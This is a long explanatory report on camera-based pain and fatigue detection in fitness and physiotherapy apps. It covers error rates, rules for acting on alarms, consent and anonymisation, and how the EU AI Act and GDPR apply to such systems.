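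An app that stops a patient at every grimace could also wrongly teach them that pain means damage and that they need rest. According to *Autoregulation in Resistance Training for Lower Limb Tendinopathy*, patients who keep believing this may avoid activity and fail to complete their rehabilitation.

Physiotherapists already have rules for responding to pain during exercise, based on the patient's own rating. In the knee arthritis trial described in *The effect on knee-joint load of instruction in analgesic use*, pain of up to 2 out of 10 counts as safe, 2 to 5 as acceptable and anything above 5 as high risk. Any extra pain must also be gone 24 hours after the session. *Efficacy of heel lifts for mid-portion Achilles tendinopathy (the LIFT trial)* sets out a similar rule, in which patients continue if their pain is 5 or lower and reduce the activity if it is higher.

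There is no single agreed limit on pain during exercise. *Painful considerations in exercise-management for rotator cuff related shoulder pain*, a review of shoulder exercise programmes, found limits of 3, 4 and 5 out of 10. One programme allowed pain to rise three points above its usual level, and some left the limit to the patient's tolerance. A camera that outputs "Medium" can't apply any of these rules, because its output doesn't include the patient's pain score, their usual pain or how they will feel the next day.

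**Pushing someone to do more because their face looked calm** is the worst of the three mistakes, because the app adds a load that the person might never have chosen. SherpaAI's language model can raise the weight for the next set or lengthen the next plank when the user's performance and exertion data suggest they are ready.

In the 1,000-set example, four of the 788 sets that raise no alarm involve harmful pain, but that rate is an average over all users. Suppose a lifter's face responds to pain as rarely as those of Picard and colleagues' least expressive volunteers, at most one time in five. If that lifter had 20 harmful sets, the camera would miss at least 16 of them. An app that added weight whenever it saw a calm face would do so after most of that lifter's harmful sets.

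The Freeletics survey gives some evidence that an app can cause injuries by raising the training load. Injuries generally became less common the longer people had trained, but reports rose in weeks 50, 63 and 79, coinciding with the app's "hell weeks" of intensified training. Users were recalling injuries from the previous nine months, so the timing is approximate.

### Asking the person, and other measurements

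Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier fitness systems for relying on self-reports, which they say may be inaccurate. Researchers have tested self-reports of effort in lifting by asking people how many more repetitions they could do, then having them continue until they fail. *Accuracy in predicting repetitions to task failure* pooled 12 such studies with 414 participants. On average, people underestimated the number of repetitions left by 0.95, and their predictions were slightly more accurate closer to failure.

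Beginners may be worse at estimating how many repetitions they have left, but the evidence conflicts. *A Weight-Dependent 1RM Prediction Equation Optimized on 303,494 Near-Failure Sets* (2026) cites a study of 141 people in which experienced trainees underestimated by one or two repetitions and less experienced ones by four or five. The pooled analysis found no effect of training status. In both, people tended to underestimate, so an app that relied on their estimates would usually stop the set too early. This wastes some training but is safer than stopping too late.

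Observers can overestimate how many repetitions a lifter has left when the lifter is close to failure. In *Seeing Effort*, 259 certified coaches watched videos of lifters doing squats and curls to failure and estimated how many repetitions were left. Their estimates were off by an average of 4.8 repetitions a third of the way through a set and 1.2 at 90% of the set. At 90%, they tended to expect about one repetition too many. The average set had 13.9 repetitions, so only one or two remained at that point.

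The coaches' years of experience made almost no difference to their error, but the error fell by 1.2 repetitions when they watched the same person do a second set of an exercise. This suggests that knowing the lifter matters more than general expertise, and a developer could expect the same of software.

Several sensors can replace or support the camera:

Lifters tend to slow down as they tire, and a sensor on the bar can measure this without seeing the face. Paulsen, Myrholt and colleagues (2025), in *Exercise type, training load, velocity loss threshold, and sets affect the relationship*, followed 19 well-trained lifters for six weeks. The correlation between bar speed and how many repetitions people felt they had left varied between individuals from trivial to very large. A single speed threshold for all users would therefore work badly. The app would have to learn each lifter's pattern,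 and for some lifters that pattern may be too weak to be useful.

In *Estimation of Resistance Training RPE using Inertial Sensors and Electromyography*, Thomas and Wahlström (2025) attached a motion sensor to the wrist and a muscle-activity sensor to the upper arm of five men aged 18 to 25, who did 1,003 biceps curls. The best model matched the men's effort ratings exactly 41.4% of the time and came within one point 85.9% of the time. Slower repetitions went with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.541). A model trained without the muscle sensor came within one point 85.6% of the time, so an ordinary smartwatch might do nearly as well.

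Those figures don't measure accuracy on new people, or even on new sets, because Thomas and Wahlström shuffled individual repetitions between training and test data. This can cause the same leak as Kreis and colleagues' shuffled frames. When they kept whole sets together for a different type of model, 73% to 75% of estimates were within one point. They attribute the drop to noise they added to the data, but the harder test may explain some of it.

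The men supplied the labels by saying a number after every repetition, so asking is practical even in the middle of a set, at least with a light dumbbell. The sensor's main advantage is that the lifter doesn't have to speak.

*Comparative Validity of Smartwatch-Derived Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* compared heart rate readings from several watches with those from an electrocardiogram. In resistance exercise, the Apple Watch's readings did not differ significantly from the electrocardiogram's, but the Galaxy, Fitbit and Garmin watches lagged when heart rate changed quickly. Even a perfect reading would be ambiguous, because a high heart rate can mean a productive workout or dangerous overexertion, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

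*Contactless Monitoring of Muscle Vibrations During Exercise with a Chaos-Inspired Radar* (2025) describes a radar that detects the vibration of working muscles without touching the body. It detected muscle fatigue after static exercise with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for a worn sensor. The two were about equal at telling light curls from heavy ones (0.74 and 0.75), but this is less useful because lifters already know the weight. In a study of the body-tracking system in *Put Your Muscle Into It*, 36 participants rated it about as helpful and trustworthy as an effort scale. Its developers intend it to be used alongside such scales.

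These sensors measure effort or fatigue, and none has been shown to detect pain. For pain, the realistic options are reading the person's face and asking them. Asking takes about two seconds, so asking after every set would take about 40 seconds in a 20-set session. The camera is most useful when something goes wrong during a set, before the next question.

### Rules for acting

The app should ask about pain after every set, and the camera can only trigger an extra question. It should use the same wording each time, such as "Any pain, from 0 to 10?" The table shows what should happen next:

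| Camera's pain estimate | User's answer | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pain above the limit | Ends the set and offers a lighter load, another exercise or the end of the session |
| High | No pain, or pain within the limit | Continues at the same load and doesn't ask again during that set |
| Low or medium | Pain above the limit | Ends the set and offers the same options |
| Low or medium | No pain, or pain within the limit | Follows the plan as if there were no camera |
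| No reading | Any answer | Follows the answer |
| Any | No answer | Pauses, and does not raise the load |

An app should ask the user before acting on an estimate of pain or fatigue. Someone lifting a heavy barbell shouldn't have to answer, so the question should wait until the bar is back on the rack. A stop button should work at any time without a question. Some patients can't answer reliably, for example after a stroke, and for them the alarm should call a member of staff to check on them.

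**The person's own report should override the score.** Some users will hide pain because they want to finish. But if only 7.5% of alarms are right, an app that overruled every user who denied pain after an alarm would be wrong at least 12 times for each time it was right. A physiotherapist should set the pain limit for a patient. A gym app has nobody to do this, so 3 out of 10, the lowest numerical limit in the shoulder programmes, would be a cautious default. The app should also ask about pain the next morning, since the physiotherapy rules include that check.

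The system should be able to return "no reading" when the classifier's confidence is low, as well as when the face is hidden or blurred. SherpaAI passes low-confidence labels along like any others.

**The system should never raise the load because the user's face looks calm.** An increase should depend on the repetitions the user completed, their own ratings of effort and pain, and their agreement. The developer should enforce this in ordinary code that rejects any other increase, because a language model can misread or fail to follow a written instruction. In a system like SherpaAI, the simplest fix is to replace the camera's pain label in the language model's input with the user's own pain rating.

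## Getting consent and limiting what is kept

Even a camera that can only trigger an extra question has to capture the user's face throughout the workout. Someone who exercises for 40 minutes three times a week spends 104 hours a year in front of it, which is more than nine million images at 25 frames a second. Users normally agree to this once, when they install the app or join the gym.

### What a user agrees to

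Agreeing to be filmed is different from agreeing to have pain inferred. A gym member may accept a camera expecting it to count repetitions. Software could use the same video to estimate pain, effort and pulse without the member noticing, so those estimates need separate permission.

In *Intelligent Sight and Sound*, Ordun, Cha and colleagues gave 29 cancer patients much more control over the recording. Most patients filmed themselves at home with a phone or computer. They chose when to open the app, pressed record and described how they felt for between 15 seconds and three minutes. The 509 videos total 316 minutes. A gym that filmed one user throughout eight 40-minute sessions would record more than that, and the user would not have chosen any of the moments.

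People also have little control over what their faces reveal. A lifter asked for a rating can say 2 and keep the rest private. Ordun and colleagues cite research in which people undergoing chemotherapy were more likely to believe that "good patients" do not complain about pain. A camera would take away their choice to keep pain private. People can also show more pain without noticing. In the alcohol experiment by Lautenbacher's team, drinking made pain more visible on people's faces while their ratings stayed about the same.

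Knowing they are being filmed may also change people's expressions. Timme and Brand told their cyclists that a camera would film their faces, and they list this as a limitation of their study. Because every rider knew, the study can't show how large the effect was. Ordun and colleagues' app blurred the live picture so that patients could centre their faces without adjusting their expressions.

Whether people in a gym exaggerate or hide pain and fatigue probably depends on who sees the score. Someone who wants a rest can grimace, and someone afraid of losing a place in the team can try to keep a straight face. Secret filming would avoid this problem but make consent impossible, so a developer should instead collect training and test data from people who have read the same notice as future customers.

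### What valid consent needs

A consent notice for a pain camera should state its purpose and name each thing the software infers. It should also give the error rates, in a form that people can use. The notice below is an illustration, with invented test results:

> This camera watches your face during each set and estimates whether you are in pain. If the estimate is high, the app asks you whether you are. The camera does not estimate your mood or pulse, or identify you. In our test on 200 people, it correctly flagged 8 in 10 painful sets and wrongly flagged 2 in 10 painless ones. Most sets are painless, so most of its alarms are false. We delete each picture within a second and each estimate once you have answered. Nobody else sees either. You can switch the camera off at any time, and the app will still ask about pain after every set.

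An average error rate can mislead the people for whom the software works worst. FaceReader failed to read synthetic Black faces far more often than synthetic White ones. If a vendor finds a gap like that in its own tests, the notice should include the error rate for each group.

The user also needs the option of an equal service without the camera. A discount for members who switch the camera on makes the others pay more for keeping it off. If the app asks about pain after every set, a user without the camera loses only the occasional extra question, so equal treatment is easy for the developer to provide. A vendor who can't offer it is probably using the camera for more than deciding when to ask an extra question.

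Users must be able to withdraw consent in the middle of a session. A lifter holding a barbell can't search through a settings menu, so the app needs a spoken command as well as a large button. The camera should stop at once, the workout should continue, and the app should delete that session's estimates without asking for a reason. A light that shows when the camera is on and a sliding lens cover would let users make sure the camera isn't recording them.

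Consent given once shouldn't last for years. The app could remind users at the start of each session that the camera is on, and ask for permission again every few months. It should also ask separately before using anyone's video for training, because a company can delete a video on request but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it.

### When an employer or a team asks

In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scanners to record staff attendance. According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the system covered 2,283 employees at 38 leisure centres and had made about seven million scans, or roughly 3,000 per employee. A pain camera that checks a face every ten seconds would make more than 3,000 checks in 13 forty-minute sessions.

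Serco's face scanners had privacy protections that a vendor of pain cameras might also advertise. Each scanner took three photographs of an employee, turned them into an encrypted map of the face and stored the map on the device. It deleted every later picture after comparing it with the stored maps, and sent on only the staff number, time and place. The ICO still found the system unlawful, because Serco could have used cards, fobs or sign-in sheets. Serco argued that staff had abused those methods, but gave no evidence that the abuse was widespread.

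Serco never claimed that its employees had consented. Its operating procedure warned that refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with the software supplier and said the employee would have to use the system on returning to work. The ICO considered that, because of the imbalance of power, employees might not have felt able to object even if Serco had told them they could.

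Serco disagreed, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. It said that it had consulted employees beforehand, that they had received the technology well and that outside lawyers had advised that it was legal. It added that the ICO had known about the scanners for years. The ICO's notice mentions only one complaint to Serco and one to the regulator. But if people fear discipline, few will complain even if they object, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence of consent.

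The information commissioner, John Edwards, said biometric data need special care because "you can't reset someone's face or fingerprint like you can reset a password" (ICO, 2024). The ICO gave Serco three months to stop the scans and destroy all the data it had no legal duty to keep.

An employer who wants to monitor workers' pain or fatigue would face the same objection. It can ask workers how they feel, rotate heavy jobs or lighten the loads, all of which are less intrusive than filming faces all day. A pain camera would also reveal more than Serco's scanners, which only confirmed who was at the door.

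Athletes are in a similar position when the person asking for consent also picks the team. A player who refuses may seem to be hiding an injury, and a player who accepts may lose their place because of a false alarm. The estimate should therefore go only to the athlete, who can choose to show it to a doctor. The coach shouldn't see it or know who has switched the camera off.

### People who can't consent, and people nobody asked

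Patients with dementia may have the most to gain from a pain camera, but their ability to consent can change from day to day. Staff should ask in simple words before each recording, and if the patient can't decide, someone with the authority to act for them must. That person should consider whether the camera is likely to lead to better pain relief, not whether it saves staff time. If the patient turns away, covers the lens or becomes upset, filming should stop, even if consent was given. The camera doesn't need to run all day, since a minute of video while staff help the patient to stand may be enough.

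Many studies film only people who can consent for themselves. Ordun and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a psychiatric condition that would prevent informed consent. This protects people, but a model trained on such videos may be used in a care home without having been tested on anyone like its residents. Researchers can include people with dementia, as Asgarian's team did when it filmed 42 care-home residents with the condition.

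For children, a parent's permission is necessary but shouldn't be enough. A 15-year-old may not want a parent or coach to know what hurts, and should be able to refuse. Ordun and colleagues planned to include 22 patients aged 12 to 17 but had enrolled none when they described their dataset, so the dataset they described can't show how well a model works on teenagers.

Younger children may reveal more in their faces than teenagers, if Kunz's team is right that people learn during childhood to restrain their expressions. Timme and Brand suggest that physical educators could use face analysis to monitor how exercisers feel "without interrupting and asking them". In schools, not asking is a reason against using it, because pupils can't easily refuse a teacher who grades them, and being asked lets them decide what to share.

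Other people in a gym haven't consented to being filmed. Software could try to ignore them, but it has to detect a face before it can discard it. It might also need face recognition to tell which face is the user's, which would mean storing a biometric template that the coaching itself doesn't require. It is simpler to position the camera so that other people aren't in view. A camera 40 centimetres from the rider, as in Timme and Brand's laboratory, can be aimed so that only a plain wall is behind the rider, which also helps the software find the rider's face. The gym should check for mirrors, since they can bring other people into the picture.

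### Insurers and sponsors who want the scores later

Years after a user agrees to coaching, an insurer, a sponsor or the app's new owner may want the scores. With the camera from the earlier 1,000-set example, those scores would show harmful pain in 21% of sets for someone who had it in 2%.

The software can also underestimate pain. If a person whose face shows little claims for a shoulder injury, the insurer could use a year of "low pain" scores against them. If the software makes more errors for one group than another, the insurer's decisions will repeat the difference.

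Deleting data protects users better than promising not to sell it. If the app uses the camera's estimate only to decide when to ask the user a question, it can delete the estimate once the user answers and keep the answer, which the user chose to give. The developer then can't use customers' records to check the camera's accuracy, so it would have to recruit volunteers for that and get their consent separately.

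### What each technical limit leaves exposed

Developers can reduce what they keep in several ways, and each leaves something behind:

| Method | What it keeps away from others | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing video on the device, then deleting it | The recording | Any score the device sends on |
| Keeping scores only | The face and its movements | A dated health record linked to an account |
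| Keeping landmarks | Skin, hair and background | The shape of the face and how it moves |
| Keeping action units | Most of the face's shape | How the face moves |
| Replacing the face | The person's appearance | Movement, voice, body and surroundings |
| Federated learning | Training videos | Changes to the model, and any scores the app sends |

Processing video on the device and then deleting it is the most useful single step, because the footage can't be stolen or reused later. It doesn't stop the system from inferring pain or fatigue. Serco's scanners kept their face maps inside the device and deleted each new picture, but employees still had no real choice about being scanned.

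**Landmarks and action units.** Bouazizi and colleagues present their landmark method as a way to protect patients, because researchers could measure action units without exposing facial images to misuse. But the 478 three-dimensional landmarks still describe the shape of a face, and their movement over time can help identify the person.

The evidence on movement comes from software that animates one person's photograph with another person's expressions. Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, tried to recognise the person behind the animation. Their network describes each frame with a set of numbers, *f*, which they treat as the sum of a fixed appearance, *a*, and a movement, *μ*. Subtracting each frame from the next removes the appearance:

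(*a* + *μ*₂) − (*a* + *μ*₁) = *μ*₂ − *μ*₁

They trained the network on 112 people and tested it on 35 others, using clips of about 2.6 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.877, so about 88% of the time it rated two videos driven by the same person as more alike than two driven by different people. If that figure held in a gym with 1,000 members, the network would on average rate about 123 of the other 999 as a better match for a clip than the right person, so one short clip would not identify anyone reliably. But Chapariniya and colleagues found that longer clips worked better, and an hour of exercise video is about 1,400 times as long as one of these clips. The people in their videos were talking, and straining faces could be easier or harder to tell apart.

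Chapariniya and colleagues cite earlier work in which action units identified people less well than distances between landmarks did, because action units smooth out subtle movements. They also cite strong identification results from blendshapes, the similar numbers that animators use to move a digital face. Action units therefore seem safer to store than landmarks, but they are not anonymous.

The amount of data kept matters as well as the type. Seventeen action units at 25 frames a second produce about a million numbers in a 40-minute session. Keeping one average per unit for each of 20 sets would leave 340 numbers, which would show almost nothing about how the face moves from moment to moment. Even then, an account name or the time of each set could identify the user. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026), which tests whether eye-tracking data reveal who someone is, concludes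 that "low dimension alone is not a privacy mechanism". Its tests did not include separate recording sessions, so they don't show that people remain identifiable from one day to the next.

**Face replacement.** Software can replace the face of a person in a video with an invented or borrowed one. *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (Muştu and Ekenel, 2025) found that such methods hide identity effectively and keep the new face steady from frame to frame. But a review, *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology*, found that many methods defeat face recognition programs but leave faces that people can still match to the originals.

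It is less clear whether face swaps preserve signs of pain. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) reports that they may preserve expression and gaze in high-quality video but are far less reliable in difficult footage, where viewers could misread the result. Gym video is often difficult footage. Face swaps can also change skin tone and apparent age, so developers couldn't rely on altered video to compare errors across demographic groups.

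In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test methods that alter faces to hide identity, though they don't apply it to pain. They run the same analysis software on the original and altered faces and score how closely the results agree, from 0 to 1, for visible traits such as expression, subtle ones such as gaze, and the pulse. They also score picture quality and how well the method hides identity.

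They then combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so that one very bad score sharply lowers the total. With equal weights, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 would give 0.20, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average.

How a processed face looked was a poor guide to whether the video still revealed a heart rate. In one example, a method that left the face visibly noisy still had a pulse score of 0.80. Another method kept expression and gaze but destroyed the pulse signal.

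The developer of a pain model could run the same comparison by giving the model the original clip and the altered one. *How Can Research on Artificial Empathy Be Enhanced by Applying Deepfakes?* reports a similar test at a Taipei hospital, which ran expression recognition on clinic videos of 327 patients before and after replacing their faces. Agreement between the two results shows only that the software responds to both clips in the same way, so the developer should also compare both results with the patients' own pain ratings.

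An anonymisation method that preserves facial signs of pain better may hide identity less well. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) describes a method that creates a new face and animates it with the original video, which keeps the person's expressions. Chapariniya and colleagues' network recognises people from this kind of transferred movement.

**Federated learning** trains a shared model without collecting the videos. Each phone improves its own copy of the model and sends the changes to the developer, who averages them over many users. An attacker who obtains one phone's changes can sometimes reconstruct training images from them, so the system should combine the changes before anyone can read them. The method protects only the training data, so an app trained this way could still send every pain score to an employer.

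### Testing the word "anonymized"

An ethics committee approved the SherpaAI study, and participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. Agarwal and colleagues write that they "anonymized" all the sensitive data they collected, including facial expressions, voice, heart rate and movement, and that only authorised staff had access. But they don't explain how they anonymised the data, and whether the data are really anonymous depends on the method.

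If the researchers replaced names with codes but kept the videos, the data were not anonymous, because the cameras recorded in full high definition and anyone who knew a participant could recognise the face. The claim of anonymity is more plausible if they deleted the videos and kept only labels such as "Medium", although a list linking codes to names would still make the participants identifiable. Restricting access is sensible, but it suggests that someone with access could learn something about a particular person.

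Ordun and colleagues were more careful. They stored no names or dates of birth, but acknowledged that faces and voices can still identify patients. They published no patients' faces and planned to have the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) control access to the dataset.

During use, SherpaAI sends its pain label to a language model over the internet, and can add the user's age, gender and previous injuries. Agarwal and colleagues list on-device processing, federated learning, clearer consent and finer control over data sharing as future work. Until a product has these, a buyer should ask to see a sample of everything that leaves the device. To check whether stored "anonymised" files still identify people, the vendor can ask someone who knows the participants to try to recognise them in the files.

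### Reusing patients' videos

Researchers want to reuse pain videos because new ones are slow to collect. Ordun and colleagues' study aimed for 112 patients. According to a copy of its registry entry, *Machine Learning to Analyze Facial Imaging, Voice and Spoken Language*, it finished in March 2024 with 83.

Besides showing their faces, these videos recorded patients talking about their illness, mood, daily activities and beliefs about their pain. The researchers asked them not to mention names or addresses, but a voice, a bedroom and a rare cancer can still identify someone. Ordun and colleagues planned for the NIH to consider each request for the data individually, partly so that patients could trust researchers to stay within the intended scientific use.

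A newer study in Rotterdam is building an archive for future studies that have not yet been designed. DecenTrialz's *Developing a Multimodal Cancer Pain Database to Support AI-Based Automatic Pain Assessment*, a copy of the registration updated in March 2026, describes a plan to film 200 adults with cancer for up to a minute each and to collect their pain scores, medication and cancer type. Participants must give written consent.

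Nobody can tell these patients which models the videos of their faces will train, but the consent form can offer separate choices about academic pain research, commercial products, research on other topics and publishing their pictures. Timme and Brand obtained a separate written agreement from the rider whose photographs appear in their paper. For patients with advanced cancer, the form should also ask what should happen to the videos after they die and who may withdraw them.

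Patients can only partly withdraw once other teams have copies of their recordings. An archive can make withdrawal more effective by letting researchers train models on its own computers, so that no video leaves. It should also record which models used which patient's recordings, so that it can leave out a withdrawn patient's recordings when a team retrains a model.

Reuse also has to be worth the intrusion. In Ordun and colleagues' first tests, a network that saw only faces correctly identified whether patients had pain 56.8% of the time, averaged over patients it had not trained on. Always answering "pain" would have been right for 16 of the 29 patients, or 55%. A model that used patients' answers to nine questions about pain, along with their sex, skin type and the time of day, reached 65.0%. Adding faces and landmarks raised this to 65.7%. The sample is small and the models were simple,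 but on this evidence faces add little once patients have answered a questionnaire.

Synthetic faces are a partial answer because developers can share them without exposing patients. Consent is still an issue, since image generators learn from photographs of real people. Synthetic faces also haven't replaced patient video so far, and in the *SynPAIN* tests they added little to real training data.

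Developers could still collect videos from fewer patients by doing early training on synthetic faces and using real videos mainly for final training and testing. The subgroup check described earlier needs about 273 people, few enough for researchers to explain the project to each person and contact them again if the purpose changes.

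## Working out which laws apply

A pain or fatigue camera can be illegal even with a careful consent notice. In the European Union, its legality depends mainly on three laws: the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Medical Device Regulation. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a vendor there has to check state privacy laws and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices. How most of these laws apply depends on what the software infers, who uses it and for what purpose, so the same camera can be legal in a living room and illegal in a warehouse.

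### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", so it is subject to requirements such as risk management, accuracy testing and human oversight.

Cameras that detect pain or fatigue fall outside the ban because of one sentence in the Act's preamble. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame, then excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Its only justification is the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. That is a good reason to allow a camera in a cockpit, but it doesn't explain why the exclusion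 covers pain, or why it should also cover an office where a manager wants to know which workers are tired.

The same facial movement can accompany a physical state or an emotion: a lowered brow can go with pain, hard effort, sadness or fear. A vendor could feed the same action units to one model that outputs "fatigue: high" and another that outputs "frustrated". In a warehouse, the ban would cover only the second output.

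The Act's objections to emotion recognition also apply to pain recognition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) repeats these objections as limited reliability, lack of specificity, limited generalisability, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Barrett's team found the first three faults in research on emotional faces. Facial signs of pain are more specific, but many people in pain show little on their faces, and a worker is no freer to refuse a pain camera than an emotion camera. Supporters of the exclusion can argue that missing a driver's fatigue may kill someone, but the ban already has an exception for safety, so the Act could have allowed fatigue cameras for drivers without excluding pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition.

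The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a "thin line" between emotions and pain or fatigue, because people can mistake the expressions of one for the other. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the Act doesn't classify stress, which, like fatigue, has physical and mental symptoms. The Commission's guidelines rule out general monitoring of stress at work, which suggests that they treat it as an emotion. A vendor might therefore be tempted to rename a stress score "fatigue". The Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and a regulator would probably see this renaming the same way.

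### Systems that infer more than one thing

The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. An example in the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggests that it can. A university may use eye-tracking software to catch cheating in an online exam, but the ban applies if the software also detects anxiety. By the same reasoning, a factory's fatigue monitor that also reported boredom would be illegal unless the medical or safety exception applied.

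Switching off the emotion feature may not protect the vendor. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, when a company puts a product on the market, the rule may apply if the technology can infer emotions. A vendor who sells to employers would be safer removing the feature.

The exception is narrow. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where they create a specific risk, such as around dangerous machines, but may not reuse the data to judge performance. Medical use requires a certified medical device. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Wolters Kluwer stresses that the safety exception is not a blanket approval for fatigue monitoring. Strictly speaking, a system that infers only fatigue doesn't need the exception, but the employer still has to justify it under data protection law.

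The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, even if the vendor has split the product into parts. In a coach like SherpaAI, that would mean judging the pain classifier together with the language model that acts on its label. Having a person approve each decision would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

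Another example in the draft is a smartwatch that infers whether its wearer is sad or bored and suggests ways to feel better. It is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. A home fitness app that estimates pain would therefore become high-risk if its developer added a message such as "You seem frustrated today".

Under the draft, a system can also be high-risk for a reason unrelated to emotions. "Biometric categorisation" means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data, and it is high-risk if the categories reveal health. The Commission's example is a system that films patients walking, infers disease from their gait, and sorts them into early and advanced stages. A system that films faces, infers pain, and sorts people into "none", "low" and "high" looks rather similar.

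A vendor could argue that pain during a set of squats is a passing state, not a category of person like a stage of disease. The Act also exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but a coaching app that can simply ask users about pain would struggle to meet the second condition. Recital 18 only covers emotion recognition, so it doesn't necessarily keep a pain camera out of the high-risk category.

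Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

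| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emotion recognition, sorting people by health, and evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

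One reason for the delay is the late arrival of the technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Buyers may still have legal duties during the delay. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the transparency duties apply from August 2026. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system must inform the people exposed to it. If a pain camera counts as biometric categorisation, that duty applies now.

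The delay also creates a gap for buyers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A gym chain that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the duties ever applying. The chain should write the important duties, such as accuracy testing and logging, into the contract.

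The amendments also make it easier to check for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of certain sensitive data, including health and ethnic origin but not age or sex. Skin tone isn't on the list, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so a developer should treat it as sensitive. Until 2026 the AI Act specifically permitted only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for bias checks. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI. For example, a gym could now check whether its camera misses more pain in members with dark skin, even if the camera isn't high-risk.

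The permission applies only if the check is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The organisation must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. A developer could point out that the *SynPAIN* faces are no substitute for a test on real people. The organisation must also replace names with codes, control access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

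It may not give the data to other parties, so a gym that recorded its members' ethnicity probably couldn't pass the file to the camera's vendor. The gym and the vendor would have to agree on who runs the test before anyone collects the data. In January 2026, before the amendments passed, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to allow this only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reports.

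Article 4a doesn't require anyone to check for bias. For a test on about 273 volunteers, like the one described earlier, asking for explicit consent is still simpler than relying on the article's permission. That permission is more useful for checking a system already in use, where members who refuse consent may differ from those who agree.

### Pain scores and face video under the GDPR

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. A pain score linked to a name or an account almost certainly qualifies. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, advised that a conclusion about a person's health counts as health data whether or not it is correct, so a vendor can't escape the rules by admitting that its model is inaccurate.

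The Court of Justice has also read the definition broadly. In October 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else.

Whether effort scores count as health data is less clear. A single 6 out of 10 for a set of squats reveals little about health, but a year of scores in which the same weight feels harder and harder could reveal an illness. When an employer uses a fatigue score to decide whether someone is fit for a shift, that score is a conclusion about health. A developer who stores effort alongside pain or pulse should treat all of it as health data.

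Face video is personal data whenever someone can recognise the person in it, but that doesn't make it biometric data. Under the GDPR, data become biometric only through technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and the strictest rules apply only if identification is the purpose. The AI Act's definition leaves out the part about identification, so it covers much more:

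| What the system holds | Health data (GDPR) | Biometric data (GDPR) | Biometric data (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video of a workout | Usually not | No | Probably not |
| Landmarks or action units used to estimate pain | Yes | Only if they can identify the person | Yes |
| Pain score linked to an account | Yes | Probably not | Arguably |
| Face template that recognises a member | No | Yes | Yes |

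The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for interpreting "biometric data" in the AI Act more broadly than the GDPR defines it. The Forum thinks the Commission disregarded the Act's preamble, under which the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. By the GDPR's narrower definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban because they don't identify anyone.

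For pain cameras the dispute matters less, because a pain score already counts as sensitive health data. To use it, the company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of special justifications, usually explicit consent or the provision of health care. It will normally have to assess the privacy risks in writing before it starts. If the video and the score never leave the user's phone and the developer can't reach them, the developer probably isn't processing personal data, which is another argument for analyzing the video on the phone.

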